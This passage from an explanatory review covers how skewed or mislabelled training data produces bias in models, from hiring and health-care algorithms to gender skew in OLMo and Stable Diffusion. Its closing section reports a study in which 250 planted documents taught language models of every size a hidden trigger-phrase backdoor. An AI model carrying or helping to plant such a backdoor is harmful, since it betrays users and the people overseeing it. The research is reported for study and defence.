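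| Prediction and disadvantaged group | Proxy strength | No added flaw | Group removed | 20% of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, women | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Income, unmarried people | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Violent crime, non-white communities | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Income, women | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin conditions, people with dark skin | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
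| Credit, people aged 25 or under | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Reoffending, Black defendants | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, non-white people | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Removing the whole group raised the average gap only from 14.5 to 15.3 points. The rise was statistically significant for women in the income and X-ray data, while the gap for unmarried people fell significantly. In the income data, deleting 80% of the women left the gap at 9 points, almost the same as when all the women were included. This is probably because the features predict income similarly for both sexes, so a model can learn most of the relevant patterns from the men's data.

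This seems to conflict with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that large models can fail badly on small groups. In their data, however, relying on a spurious feature gave the wrong answer for the minority, so what a model learned from the majority did not carry over. Most of the models in the table are also simple and have few features. The X-ray network is closer to the high-dimensional case, and its gap widened from 1 point to 6. The results are therefore weak evidence that large models can do without a group's data.

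### A small share of the data, a large share of the group

Flipping a fifth of the positive labels raised the average gap to 20.5 points, and the increase was significant in four of the eight comparisons. For women in the income data, the gap rose from 8 points to 21. High-earning women made up 3.6% of the records, so the flipped labels were about 0.7% of the dataset (ε ≈ 0.007). Flipping them widened the gap as much as deleting all the women's records, which were 32% of the dataset.

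The models passed on part of the label bias but did not amplify it. A model that copied the flipped labels exactly would miss 20% of the high-earning women and none of the high-earning men, a gap of 20 points. The measured gap rose by 13 points, and it rose by less than 20 points in each of the eight comparisons. A contamination rate below 1% did so much damage because the errors were concentrated in a small group.

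Ceccon and colleagues write that unfairness grew with label bias in every experiment, but the gap for Black defendants was slightly smaller with all positive labels flipped than with none. They also suggest that once a fifth of a group's positive labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out of training. Leaving it out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, but in five of those the difference was smaller than its reported uncertainty. Only the result for unmarried people was reasonably clear.

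Label bias is hard to detect. If the test data come from the same source as the training data, they contain the same wrong labels, so when a model wrongly rejects a woman, the test counts the decision as correct. Missing records are easier to notice because a developer can compare a group's share of the data with its share of the population.

### Health-care costs as a measure of need

A well-documented case of label bias comes from US health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that helped hospitals choose patients for an extra-care programme. The algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs, and hospitals treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need. But Black patients generated lower costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they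 had less access to care. The algorithm therefore underestimated their needs, even though it did not use race as a feature.

Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of automatically qualified patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

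The evidence that the label caused the disparity is strong. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so general inaccuracy does not explain the disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the same kind of patient data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

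The case shows that a flaw in training data can change decisions about people, but not that a large model can turn a few bad records into a large disparity. The cost figures were accurate, and the fault was using cost as the label for every patient.

### How proxies direct the harm

A model can apply label bias to one group only if its features identify, at least roughly, who belongs to that group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women all repaid their loans, but the lender recorded 20 of the women as defaulters. If the features carry no information about sex, the model predicts a 90% chance of repayment for everyone, because 180 of 200 similar people are recorded as having repaid. If a proxy reveals sex perfectly, the model trained on the same wrong labels can predict a 100% chance for men and 80% for women.

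This matches the pattern in the table. When all the positive labels were flipped, the four comparisons with the strongest proxies had the widest gaps, from 48 to 67 points. The two with the weakest proxies showed no significant increase in the gap. In one of those two, the employment data, the harm spread across both groups because the model accepted fewer deserving people from each.

Because datasets differ in other ways too, Ceccon and colleagues also removed features from a single dataset, starting with those most correlated with group membership. Cutting the income data from 13 features to 5 reduced the proxy strength for gender from 0.93 to 0.56, and label bias then widened the gap less. This is better evidence that proxies matter, although the removed features may also have helped to predict income.

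More features give a model more ways to recover group membership. The X-ray network identified a patient's sex from the image almost perfectly, with a score of 0.998. An X-ray has no single revealing column that can simply be deleted, as a table might.

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a well-known example of discrimination through proxies, though the public evidence is limited. According to Dastin (2018), in Reuters' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, the company's models learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The models marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers corrected for those terms but could not rule out that the models would discriminate in other ways. Amazon later disbanded the team and said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate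 candidates.

Dastin relied on anonymous sources familiar with the project, and Amazon published neither the data nor the models. The training data are a plausible cause, but outsiders cannot tell which flaw was responsible. If the models were trained on both hired and rejected applicants, a shortage of women would not by itself give the word "women's" a negative weight. CVs containing the word would also need worse recorded outcomes, which would point to label bias or to real differences between the applicants. If the models instead selected CVs that resembled earlier ones, the shortage alone could be enough.

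An accent can also act as a proxy, since it can reveal where someone grew up. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the advice that speech models gave to speakers with six accents, using another AI model as the judge. In one analysis that pooled the models, no accent did significantly worse than mainstream US English, but results for individual models varied more. The difference in helpfulness between the best- and worst-served accents was about four times as large in LFM2-Audio as in Qwen3-Omni (0.59 points against 0.14), and LFM2-Audio was least helpful to speakers with Eastern European accents. Comparing outputs can reveal unequal treatment, but it cannot show that the training data caused it.

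### Where missing data do matter

Under-representation has clearer effects in medical imaging. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise diseases in chest X-rays, varying the training images from all male to all female. The networks were less accurate for whichever sex was under-represented, even when it made up a quarter of the images.

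Larrazabal and colleagues controlled the mix and repeated the training many times, so there is little doubt that the imbalance caused the difference. But they tested research models, not a tool in clinical use, so they did not show that any patient received worse care.

Ceccon and colleagues used one of the same X-ray collections and found effects in the same direction. In *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a short version of the study, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues write that under-representation widened gaps only when a group was missing altogether. But their table also marks a significant increase in the X-ray gap, from 1 point to 4, after they deleted 20% of the women. Even a small increase can matter in a hospital. If detection in men stays the same, a gap 5 points wider means 50 more missed diagnoses for every 1,000 women who have the disease.

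The effect of a data shortage also depends on what the model is for. Some banks and security agencies use outlier detection to flag unusual records, which can single out members of small groups. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu tested this on simulated populations in which two equally large groups had the same rate of genuine outliers. They then deleted up to 80% of one group, added noise to its measurements, or introduced other flaws. All four detection methods became unfair under some conditions, but the methods were vulnerable to different flaws.

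Ding and colleagues add that natural differences between groups can have the same effect as flaws in the data. If one group's measurements vary more, a method that treats extreme values as suspicious will flag more of that group's members. An unfair result therefore does not prove that the data is contaminated, and cleaning the data will not always fix it.

### How a cut-off turns a small shift into a large gap

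Suppose an employer uses a model to score 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women. With clean data, each group's scores would follow a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. Label bias in the training data lowers every woman's score by 2 points, less than 3% of the average. The employer interviews everyone who scores above a cut-off.

| Cut-off | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate as a share of men's | Four-fifths rule |
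|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 500 | 421 | 84% | Passes |
| 80 | 159 | 115 | 72% | Fails |
| 90 | 23 | 14 | 61% | Fails |

The same 2-point shift affects the ratio more in each row as the employer becomes more selective. A bell curve falls steeply far from the average, so a small shift removes a large share of the few people above a high cut-off. Lowering women's scores by 1 point would be enough to fail the four-fifths rule at a cut-off of 90, while it would take a little over 2.5 points at a cut-off of 70.

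The difference in percentage points shrinks as the cut-off rises, from 7.9 at 70 to 0.9 at 90, even though women's relative chances are worst at 90.

A small shift also does more damage when many applicants have similar scores. With the same 2-point shift but a standard deviation of 4 instead of 10, a cut-off of 70 would still select 500 men but only 309 women. The women's selection rate would be 62% of the men's, and the gap would be 19 percentage points.

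The ratio between two groups' selection rates is unreliable when few people are selected. If an employer picks two men and one woman from groups of equal size, the women's rate is 50% of the men's, but selecting one more woman would remove the gap. Courts and regulators therefore also consider whether a disparity could be due to chance.

Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity. Suppose one job attracts 100 applicants from group A and 300 from group B, and the employer selects 60% of A and 42% of B. A second, more competitive job attracts 300 applicants from A and 100 from B, and the employer selects 20% of A and 14% of B. In each job, B's selection rate is 70% of A's. Across both jobs, though, the employer selected 120 of 400 applicants from A (30%) and 140 of 400 from B (35%), so B appears to have the advantage.

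Audits of a hiring tool found no significant racial disparities, apparently because they pooled results. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) reports on a later Stanford-led study of the tool, which consists of assessments from the hiring platform pymetrics. About 29,000 more applications from Asian job seekers would have advanced if the tool had selected them at the same rate as the most-selected racial group for each position. This figure measures unequal selection and does not show whether flawed training data caused it.

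### What a claimant has to prove

Disparate-impact claims in the US are based on outcomes, so a rejected job applicant does not have to find the contaminated records or explain how the model learned from them. The applicant still has to tie the disparity to a particular practice, such as a screening tool, and the employer can defend that practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defence succeeds, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. Age claims are harder to win because the employer can rely on any reasonable factor other than age.

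The training data can still matter to whether an alternative exists. In the health-care case, Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a different label would select far more Black patients. A claimant who could show something similar for a hiring model, without making it worse at predicting job performance, would have a concrete alternative to propose.

*Mobley v. Workday* will test how this law applies to a company that supplies screening software. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed people with similar age claims to join the case, and more than 15,000 have done so. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that a federal judge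 has also let claims under California law proceed because Workday is headquartered there.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group of applicants bringing the age claim and to refuse to certify wider classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that it is a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined the age claim. It also says that the three features at issue came from two companies, were trained on different data, and work only when a customer switches them on and configures them.

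Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that the hearing on breaking up the age group is set for 9 March 2027. The dispute is currently about whether applicants can sue together, and the court has not decided whether the software discriminated. Even without a duty to trace bad records, claimants must connect a disparity to a practice. Workday's argument shows why this is hard if each employer used a different combination of features. Mills also reports that a Connecticut law, in force since October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

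The European Union's AI Act regulates training data directly. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and lending. Their training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent or reduce them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

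A developer could meet the requirements on representation and errors and still build a discriminatory model. The hospitals' cost records, for example, were accurate, but the developers treated cost as a measure of need. Article 10's requirement that developers state their assumptions about what the data measure is a more useful safeguard against that mistake, because it would force them to state this one.

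Ceccon and colleagues note that the rules leave developers to work out how to look for bias in practice. They propose a "data bias profile" with three measurements: the difference in the groups' shares of the data, how much worse a model separates positive from negative cases in the disadvantaged group, and the strength of the proxies. The profile has no thresholds for acceptable bias. It also does not distinguish bad records from real differences between the groups, so a developer still needs to know how people produced the labels.

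## How much skewed data shifts what generative models produce

Generative models, which produce text or images, usually learn from data that has no labels for a developer to check. Any skew is in the text and images themselves, and few companies publish their training data. Most direct evidence therefore comes from open models, whose training data researchers can search and compare with the models' output.

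### Gender and occupation in OLMo

The Allen Institute for AI released the language model OLMo 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, along with Dolma, the collection of about three trillion tokens that supplied its training text. In *How far can bias go?*, Thaler and colleagues used both to measure how strongly the data and the model associate 220 occupations with men or women.

The researchers sampled 100,000 training documents per occupation and counted gendered words, such as "she", "him" and "father", in sentences that mention the occupation. They then wrote 23 prompts, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", and generated 50 continuations per prompt for every occupation under four decoding settings. This produced about a million texts from the base model, which has had no post-training. They counted a text as male or female only if all its gendered words were of the same gender,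 and discarded the rest.

Their stereotype score for an occupation is the total variation distance between the observed split and an even one:

score = ½ × (|men's share − 0.5| + |women's share − 0.5|)

With two groups, the score is the distance between women's share and 0.5. An occupation with 30% or 70% women scores 0.20. The highest score is 0.5, for an occupation that the text associates with only one gender.

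In the data, only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female, with homemaker the highest at 85%. The average score rose from 0.25 in the data to 0.35 in the base model's texts. Women's share fell by an average of 8.5 percentage points, and it fell in 21 of the 22 occupational sectors. The largest drop was 15.7 points, in farming, fishing and forestry. Occupations with few women in the data generally had few in the outputs, so the model reproduced the pattern in its data but shifted most of it towards men.

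The headline score rose by 0.10, but 17 of the 22 sector scores rose by less than that and one fell. The simple average of the sector scores rose from 0.20 to 0.26. These scores may be lower because male-leaning and female-leaning jobs in the same sector, such as surgeon and nurse, partly cancel out.

Only the score for personal care, which leaned female in the data, fell. It dropped from 0.08 to 0.02 because women's majority there shrank. A lower score counts as less stereotyping, although women lost about as many points in personal care as in management or computing.

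In the base model, decoding settings and the type of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. But Thaler and colleagues tried no temperature below 0.7, so lower ones could still have a larger effect.

Some of the measured rise could also come from the counting method, which includes every gendered word in the data but excludes outputs that mix male and female words. Suppose that 70% of gendered words are male and that each text contains two, chosen independently. Then 49% of texts are all male and 9% are all female, so excluding the mixed texts raises men's share to 49 / 58, or 84%. The real effect is probably much smaller, because the gendered words in a short text tend to refer to the same person, but it would still look like amplification.

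### When prompts don't match the training data

A larger problem for such comparisons is the mismatch between captions and prompts that Seshadri and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion. For 62 occupations, they compared the pictures it generated from four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", with training pictures whose captions mention the same occupation. On average, women's share was 12.6 percentage points further from 50% in the generated pictures than in the training pictures, which looks like strong amplification.

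However, the prompts did not state the person's gender, while about 60% of the captions did, and people who write captions mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Among training pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women gave the gender, compared with 30% for men. If 20 of 100 mechanics were women, about 6 women and 56 men would have captions that didn't state gender, so women would make up about 10% of that group.

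Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but 10% of those in the generated ones. They also made up 10% of the engineers in training pictures whose captions did not state a gender. When the prompt said only "engineer", the model therefore reproduced the share of women in those pictures almost exactly.

Seshadri and colleagues then repeated the comparison with training captions that were more like the prompts:

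| Training pictures used for comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the occupation | 12.6 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.7 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.8 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompt, without gender words | 4.4 points |

The two corrections together removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.7 points. That figure understates the problem, because many of those captions state a gender and the model produced the stated gender 98% of the time. For captions that don't state a gender, amplification was 2.1 points.

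The remaining 4.4 points are also an average of very different results. Amplification was 8.7 points for prompts that began "A portrait photo of" and only 1.1 points for those that began "A photo of the face of". For two of the four prompts, it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Small changes in wording could reverse the skew. Portrait photos of an attorney usually showed a man, while photos of an attorney "at work" more often showed a woman. The averages exclude occupations whose majority gender differed between the training images and the generated ones.

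The corrected figure better shows whether the model exaggerated what it had learned. But users of image generators tend to type short prompts, so they see the uncorrected gap. If a company illustrates its careers page with pictures of "an engineer", 10% of them will show women, although 25% of the engineers in the training data were women. The cause is a skew in which people the captions describe as women or men, which a count of the people in the pictures would miss.

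The same mismatch could inflate the result for OLMo. Thaler and colleagues' prompts avoid gender, while web text contains phrases like "female engineer", which specify a worker's gender because it is unusual for the job. This is harder to correct for in text, where gendered words are the only evidence of a person's gender. A researcher could discard sentences that use "female" or "male" to describe the worker and keep those where a pronoun gives the gender. The rise from 0.25 to 0.35 is evidence that the base model's texts contain fewer women than its training data. Without such a check, it is weaker evidence that the model amplified the bias.

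### How post-training can overshoot

Thaler and colleagues also tested two post-trained versions of OLMo 7B. The first had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The second, called Instruct, was further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

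| | Average stereotype score | Average change in women's share from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma sample | 0.25 | – |
| Base model | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| Instruct | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

Fine-tuning brought the average score below that of the data. The Instruct model has the same score as the data but skews the opposite way, over-representing women in most occupations. The matching scores therefore don't mean that post-training returned the model to the skew in its data.

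Compared with the data, the Instruct model raised women's share by 52 percentage points in the life and social sciences and by 10 in construction. Women's average share rose, but the difference between these two sectors widened by 42 points, which sharpened a familiar division between jobs.

The post-training data explain part of the change. In the fine-tuning examples, 61% of the gendered associations were male, which is more balanced than Dolma. In the preference data, both kinds of answer leaned male, but the average imbalance was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the rejected answers pushed the model away from stereotypes. This could also explain why the model overshot. Imitating either dataset would leave a model leaning male, but DPO learns from the difference between preferred and rejected answers, which favours women,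 and the resulting push need not stop at an even split.

That explanation remains untested, and some of the difference between the models may come from the prompts. The base model can't follow instructions reliably, so it received unfinished statements to continue, while the post-trained models received requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a [occupation]".

### A small surplus and a large shift

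A newer version of OLMo shows a larger mismatch between data and outputs. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed OLMo 3 7B through three stages of post-training. They prompted each version for short stories about a worker in one of 15 occupations, without stating the worker's gender, and then used another language model to classify the worker's gender in each story. On stories whose prompts had stated the gender, this classifier matched the prompt 90.5% of the time.

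| Stage | What the model learns from | Odds of a female character, relative to the base model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | 2.31 (1.72 to 3.11) |
| DPO | Preferred and rejected answers | 2.77 (1.65 to 4.65) |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Tasks whose answers a program can check | 3.14 (2.14 to 4.62) |

The odds are the chance of a female character divided by the chance of a male one, so the last row does not mean three times as many women. If half of the base model's characters in some job were women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise their share to 76%. If only 5% were women, their share would rise to 14%. The increase after fine-tuning is well established, but the further increase at each later stage is less certain because the intervals overlap heavily.

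Occupation affected a character's gender far more than the stage of training did. Compared with an artist, a secretary had about eight times the odds of being female, and a carpenter had less than a hundredth of the odds. Post-training made more characters female without removing the base model's stereotypes about which jobs women do.

Gadhia and colleagues then searched the fine-tuning data, about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and answers, for the source of the shift. Female words outnumbered male ones by 7.7%, but most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly in connection with men.

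A surplus of 7.7% corresponds to odds of 1.08, but the model's odds rose by a factor of 2.31 after fine-tuning on that data. A slight lean can grow in known ways, such as when a model picks the likeliest word every time. But the researchers used the same four temperatures at every stage, so temperature alone can't explain the difference between stages. The data also link these particular jobs to men, which is the opposite of the model's shift. For the small surplus to be the cause, the model would have to respond strongly to the overall balance of gendered words while ignoring or reversing that link.

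The other reading is that something else caused the shift, and there are several candidates:

- **The prompts changed.** As with OLMo 7B, the base model received the opening of a story and the later versions received an instruction. The change of prompt coincides with the largest jump in the odds. It can't explain any differences among the three post-trained versions, which all had the same prompts.
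- **The audit of occupations covered only half of each exchange.** Gadhia and colleagues classified the gender of workers in the users' messages. Fine-tuning usually teaches a model to imitate the answers, which could contain many more women in these jobs.
- **The later stages used other data.** The audit did not cover the preference pairs or the tasks with checkable answers.
- **Post-training may have narrowed the model's outputs.** If the base model already favoured women for a job, concentrating on the likeliest answer would add more of them. This should also have made carpenters and mechanics more reliably male. The analysis estimates a single odds ratio for all 15 jobs, so it can't show whether that happened.

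Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither the surplus of female words nor the mentions of occupations explains the direction or size of the shift, which seems right. Their finding is good evidence that outputs can shift a lot without a matching skew in the measured data, but weak evidence that a small skew was amplified.

The base models of the two OLMo generations also differ in their gender skew. OLMo 7B under-represented women in most occupations, while the base version of OLMo 3 over-represented them among its characters, relative to the US workforce, in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues checked. Different training data could explain this, but so could the prompts, since those for OLMo 3 told the model to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity.

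Speech translation models also don't simply mirror their training data. When an English speaker says "I am a doctor", a model translating into a language with grammatical gender often has to choose a masculine or feminine form. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) compared these choices with the training data, which leaned masculine for the terms it studied. None of the models closely followed the gender associations of individual terms. Evidently, a model can come to favor one gender overall without copying the proportions for each word.

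### Changing the data and retraining

Comparing a corpus with a model's outputs can't establish what caused the difference between them. A better test is to change the corpus, train the model again and see whether its behaviour changes. Few researchers can afford to do this with a full-sized model, so they either briefly retrain a large model or train a small one from scratch.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *Rewriting History*, using two sizes of OLMo 2. They gave the models sentences that mention two workers and one pronoun, and asked which worker the pronoun referred to. They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit a stereotype, such as a male developer, and sentences that contradict it.

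The experiment had four steps:

1. Find the occupations for which a saved version of the model gave the right answer when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and the wrong one when it did not.
2. Go back to an earlier saved version and find the documents that the model read next.
3. In documents that mention those occupations, change the pronouns that fit the stereotype to the other gender.
4. Repeat that part of training with the edited documents in the same order, and compare the result with a repeat on the original documents.

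The swap reduced the gap in both models, for both male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped jobs. The smaller, 1-billion-parameter model started with more bias and improved more. Nadkarni and colleagues ran each version three times because even identical training gave slightly different results. They note that Biderman and colleagues had also reduced gender bias in 2023 by swapping pronouns, in that case late in pretraining.

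This is strong evidence that the pairing of pronouns and occupations in training text causes some of the bias, since almost nothing else differed between the runs. It is weaker evidence about finished models, because the edited stretch came early in pretraining and later text could undo the change or add to it. That stretch lasted 500 training steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one.

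The same paper's experiments on factual knowledge show why editing matching documents may not be enough. The researchers removed recent documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". The models then learned fewer of these facts, but their accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of a simple guessing rule. They may have learned the remaining facts from earlier documents or from indirect links between documents. Gender associations could survive an edit in the same way.

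Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) took the second approach in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, training small models from scratch on about 100 million words. Training took about 30 hours of graphics processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT, an older language model. They measured bias by how often a model preferred a stereotypical sentence or phrase to one that contradicted the stereotype. A model with no preference would score 50%.

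Male words were about twice as common as female ones in the original corpus. To balance them, the researchers copied every sentence that contained a gendered word and swapped the gender in the copy. This made the corpus 59% larger, so they also trained a control model on a corpus enlarged with the same number of randomly chosen duplicates. Balancing clearly reduced bias, while random duplication reduced it only a little, so the benefit came mostly from the balance and not from the extra text. The model trained on the balanced corpus learned some grammar more slowly at first, but nearly caught up with longer training.

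A similar test deleted toxic and hateful sentences, which made up 3.4% of the corpus. This reduced bias substantially and made the model slightly worse at language tasks. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt language ability equally, without a comparable reduction in bias. The toxic sentences were ordinary text that nobody had planted to influence the model, yet their effect on bias was out of proportion to their number. This may be because toxic text contains far more stereotypes per sentence than the rest of the corpus, so the result does not show that the model amplified the bias in those sentences.

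Trhlik and colleagues had a larger language model, Llama 3.3, rewrite the toxic sentences to remove the toxicity while keeping their meaning. This reduced bias only slightly, and less than deleting the sentences did, possibly because the rewriting introduced Llama's own biases.

The small model is a reasonable guide to how BERT would respond, because existing methods for reducing bias changed the two in very similar ways, with a correlation of 0.98. It is a weaker guide to current chatbots, because it fills in missing words, as BERT does, rather than writing long passages, and because models' preferences between prepared sentences correlate only loosely with their behavior in use. Trhlik and colleagues recommend that developers use such models to find promising methods, then check those methods on larger models.

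### What filtering can remove

Deleting harmful text can also skew representation. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a large collection of web pages whose creators had removed any page containing a word from a blocklist. They found that this filter disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. A blocklist removes a page whether a word on it is used as an insult or by people discussing their own identity.

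Filtering out hostile text would lower a model's stereotype score even if the model also became worse at understanding the people whose writing the filter removed. Developers would therefore need to check whose text the filter removes and test the model separately on the language those people use.

Models can judge people by the way they write, as the study of German dialects showed. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study in which ten models assessed people as possible tenants, neighbours or roommates, based on sentences with the same meaning written in four varieties of English, including African American Vernacular English and Nigerian Pidgin. The study found that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes. This is a reason to care about which dialects a filter removes, but it doesn't show that filtering caused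 the stereotypes, because hostile text about a dialect's speakers, or a shortage of text by them, could produce the same result.

### Acceptable outputs and stereotyped processing

Gadhia and colleagues also prompted OLMo 3 for stories, specifying the character's gender, and measured how much the stories about each kind of worker varied in content. In the base model, stories about women varied slightly more than stories about men. After each stage of post-training, they varied less, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, because post-training had made the stories about men much more varied but those about women only slightly more so, or not measurably. The versions that produced more female characters therefore also produced a narrower range of stories about women than about men, which a count of female characters would not have shown.

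Bias can also persist in a model after a remedy has improved its test scores. Some methods leave the training data unchanged and remove the directions that encode gender from a trained model's internal representations. Trhlik and colleagues warn that such methods often only mask bias. A more flexible test frequently still detects gender information that a simple test no longer finds.

Lai and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2026 that a model can give acceptable answers while the processing behind them remains stereotyped. A model that passes tests for offensive answers may therefore still rely on stereotypes in a task where they are harder to notice, such as ranking job applicants. But researchers cannot tell from stereotyped processing in a finished model which training text produced it, how skewed that text was, or whether the model made the skew worse.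 To find out, they would have to change the text, retrain the model and examine its processing as well as its answers.

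## How few training records can change a model's bias

The most direct way to find out how much one document contributes to a model's bias is to remove it, retrain the model and measure the bias again. For a collection of a million articles, that would mean training a million models. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) estimated the effect of removing documents without retraining the model for each one. They found that removing a few well-chosen documents could reduce or even reverse a bias.

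### Tracing a bias to individual documents

Their method uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's parameters would change if a record were missing. Training stops where the records' pulls on the parameters balance. Without one record, the parameters shift until the remaining pulls balance again. For a model trained on n records, the shift is roughly

change in parameters ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × g

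Here g is the missing record's gradient at the end of training, and H is the curvature of the average error over all the records, which measures how sharply that error rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

The simplest case is a model with one parameter that learns the average of its data. Suppose 100 records average 50 and one of them is 150. If the error on a record is half the squared difference, that record's gradient is 50 − 150 = −100 and the curvature is 1. The formula predicts that removing the record lowers the average by 1, and the actual drop is 1.01.

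Brunet and colleagues applied this to GloVe, which builds word embeddings from counts of how often words appear near each other. They estimated how each document's removal would move the words in a bias test, then recalculated the score. The test, which Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had developed, measures how much more closely science words than arts words are associated with men:

score = (average male lean of science words − average male lean of arts words) / standard deviation

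A word's male lean is its average similarity to words such as "he" and "brother" minus its average similarity to words such as "she" and "sister".

The score was 0.96 on 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia. The researchers then removed the articles with the largest estimated effects and retrained the embeddings to check those estimates.

| Articles removed | Share of the collection | Change when chosen to lower the score | Change when chosen to raise it |
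|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03% | −40% | +32% |
| 30 | 0.10% | −57% | +53% |
| 100 | 0.34% | −147% | +79% |
| 300 | 1.02% | −187% | +84% |

A fall of more than 100% means the association reversed. Removing 1,000 of 1.4 million *New York Times* articles (0.07%) was enough to reverse it. The estimates ranked the effects of different removals very accurately but understated the change when the bias reversed.

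The effect depended on which articles the researchers chose. Of 36 sets they picked at random, 34 had no significant effect. Accidental errors scattered through a collection would probably behave more like the random sets. The influential articles were also not obviously contaminated. Many that raised the score were ordinary reports on male scientists and engineers, including obituaries of astronomers.

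The score is also fragile because it depends on short lists of words, some of them rare. Many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers". "Astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their lists, and a handful of documents can greatly change a rare word's position in the embedding. The effect also appeared in word2vec, another kind of embedding, where removing 10,000 *New York Times* articles, or 0.7%, lowered the score from 1.35 to 0.11 without a significant loss of performance on word analogies. The articles therefore affected more than one model, but the percentages in the table probably exaggerate how easily a few documents could change a model's treatment of gender in general.

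### When the number of records matters more than the share

In the simplest theory, the damage depends on the contaminated share of the data. Adding clean records to a fixed number of bad ones, for instance, shrinks the ε√d shift in an average towards zero. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a case where the damage does not shrink in this way.

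Researchers trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, which included planted documents designed to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Models of every size learned the behaviour about equally well from 250 planted documents, but none learned it from 100.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, so the contaminated share is 420,000 divided by the size of the corpus:

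| Training corpus | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |
| 3 trillion tokens (about the size of Dolma) | 0.000014% | about 62,500 |

The last row extends the calculation to a size that Souly and colleagues did not test. If success depends on the number of planted documents, planting a behaviour becomes easier as corpora grow, because a larger corpus offers more places to put the same 250 documents. It would become harder if success depended on their share of the corpus.

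One possible explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. But the number of planted records also mattered most when the researchers varied the clean data and kept the model the same. In one fine-tuning experiment, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 records made little difference.

The main limit on this result is the kind of behaviour tested. The trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, so gibberish follows it every time, however many clean documents the corpus contains. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a narrow set of behaviours, and they did not test whether these survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour.

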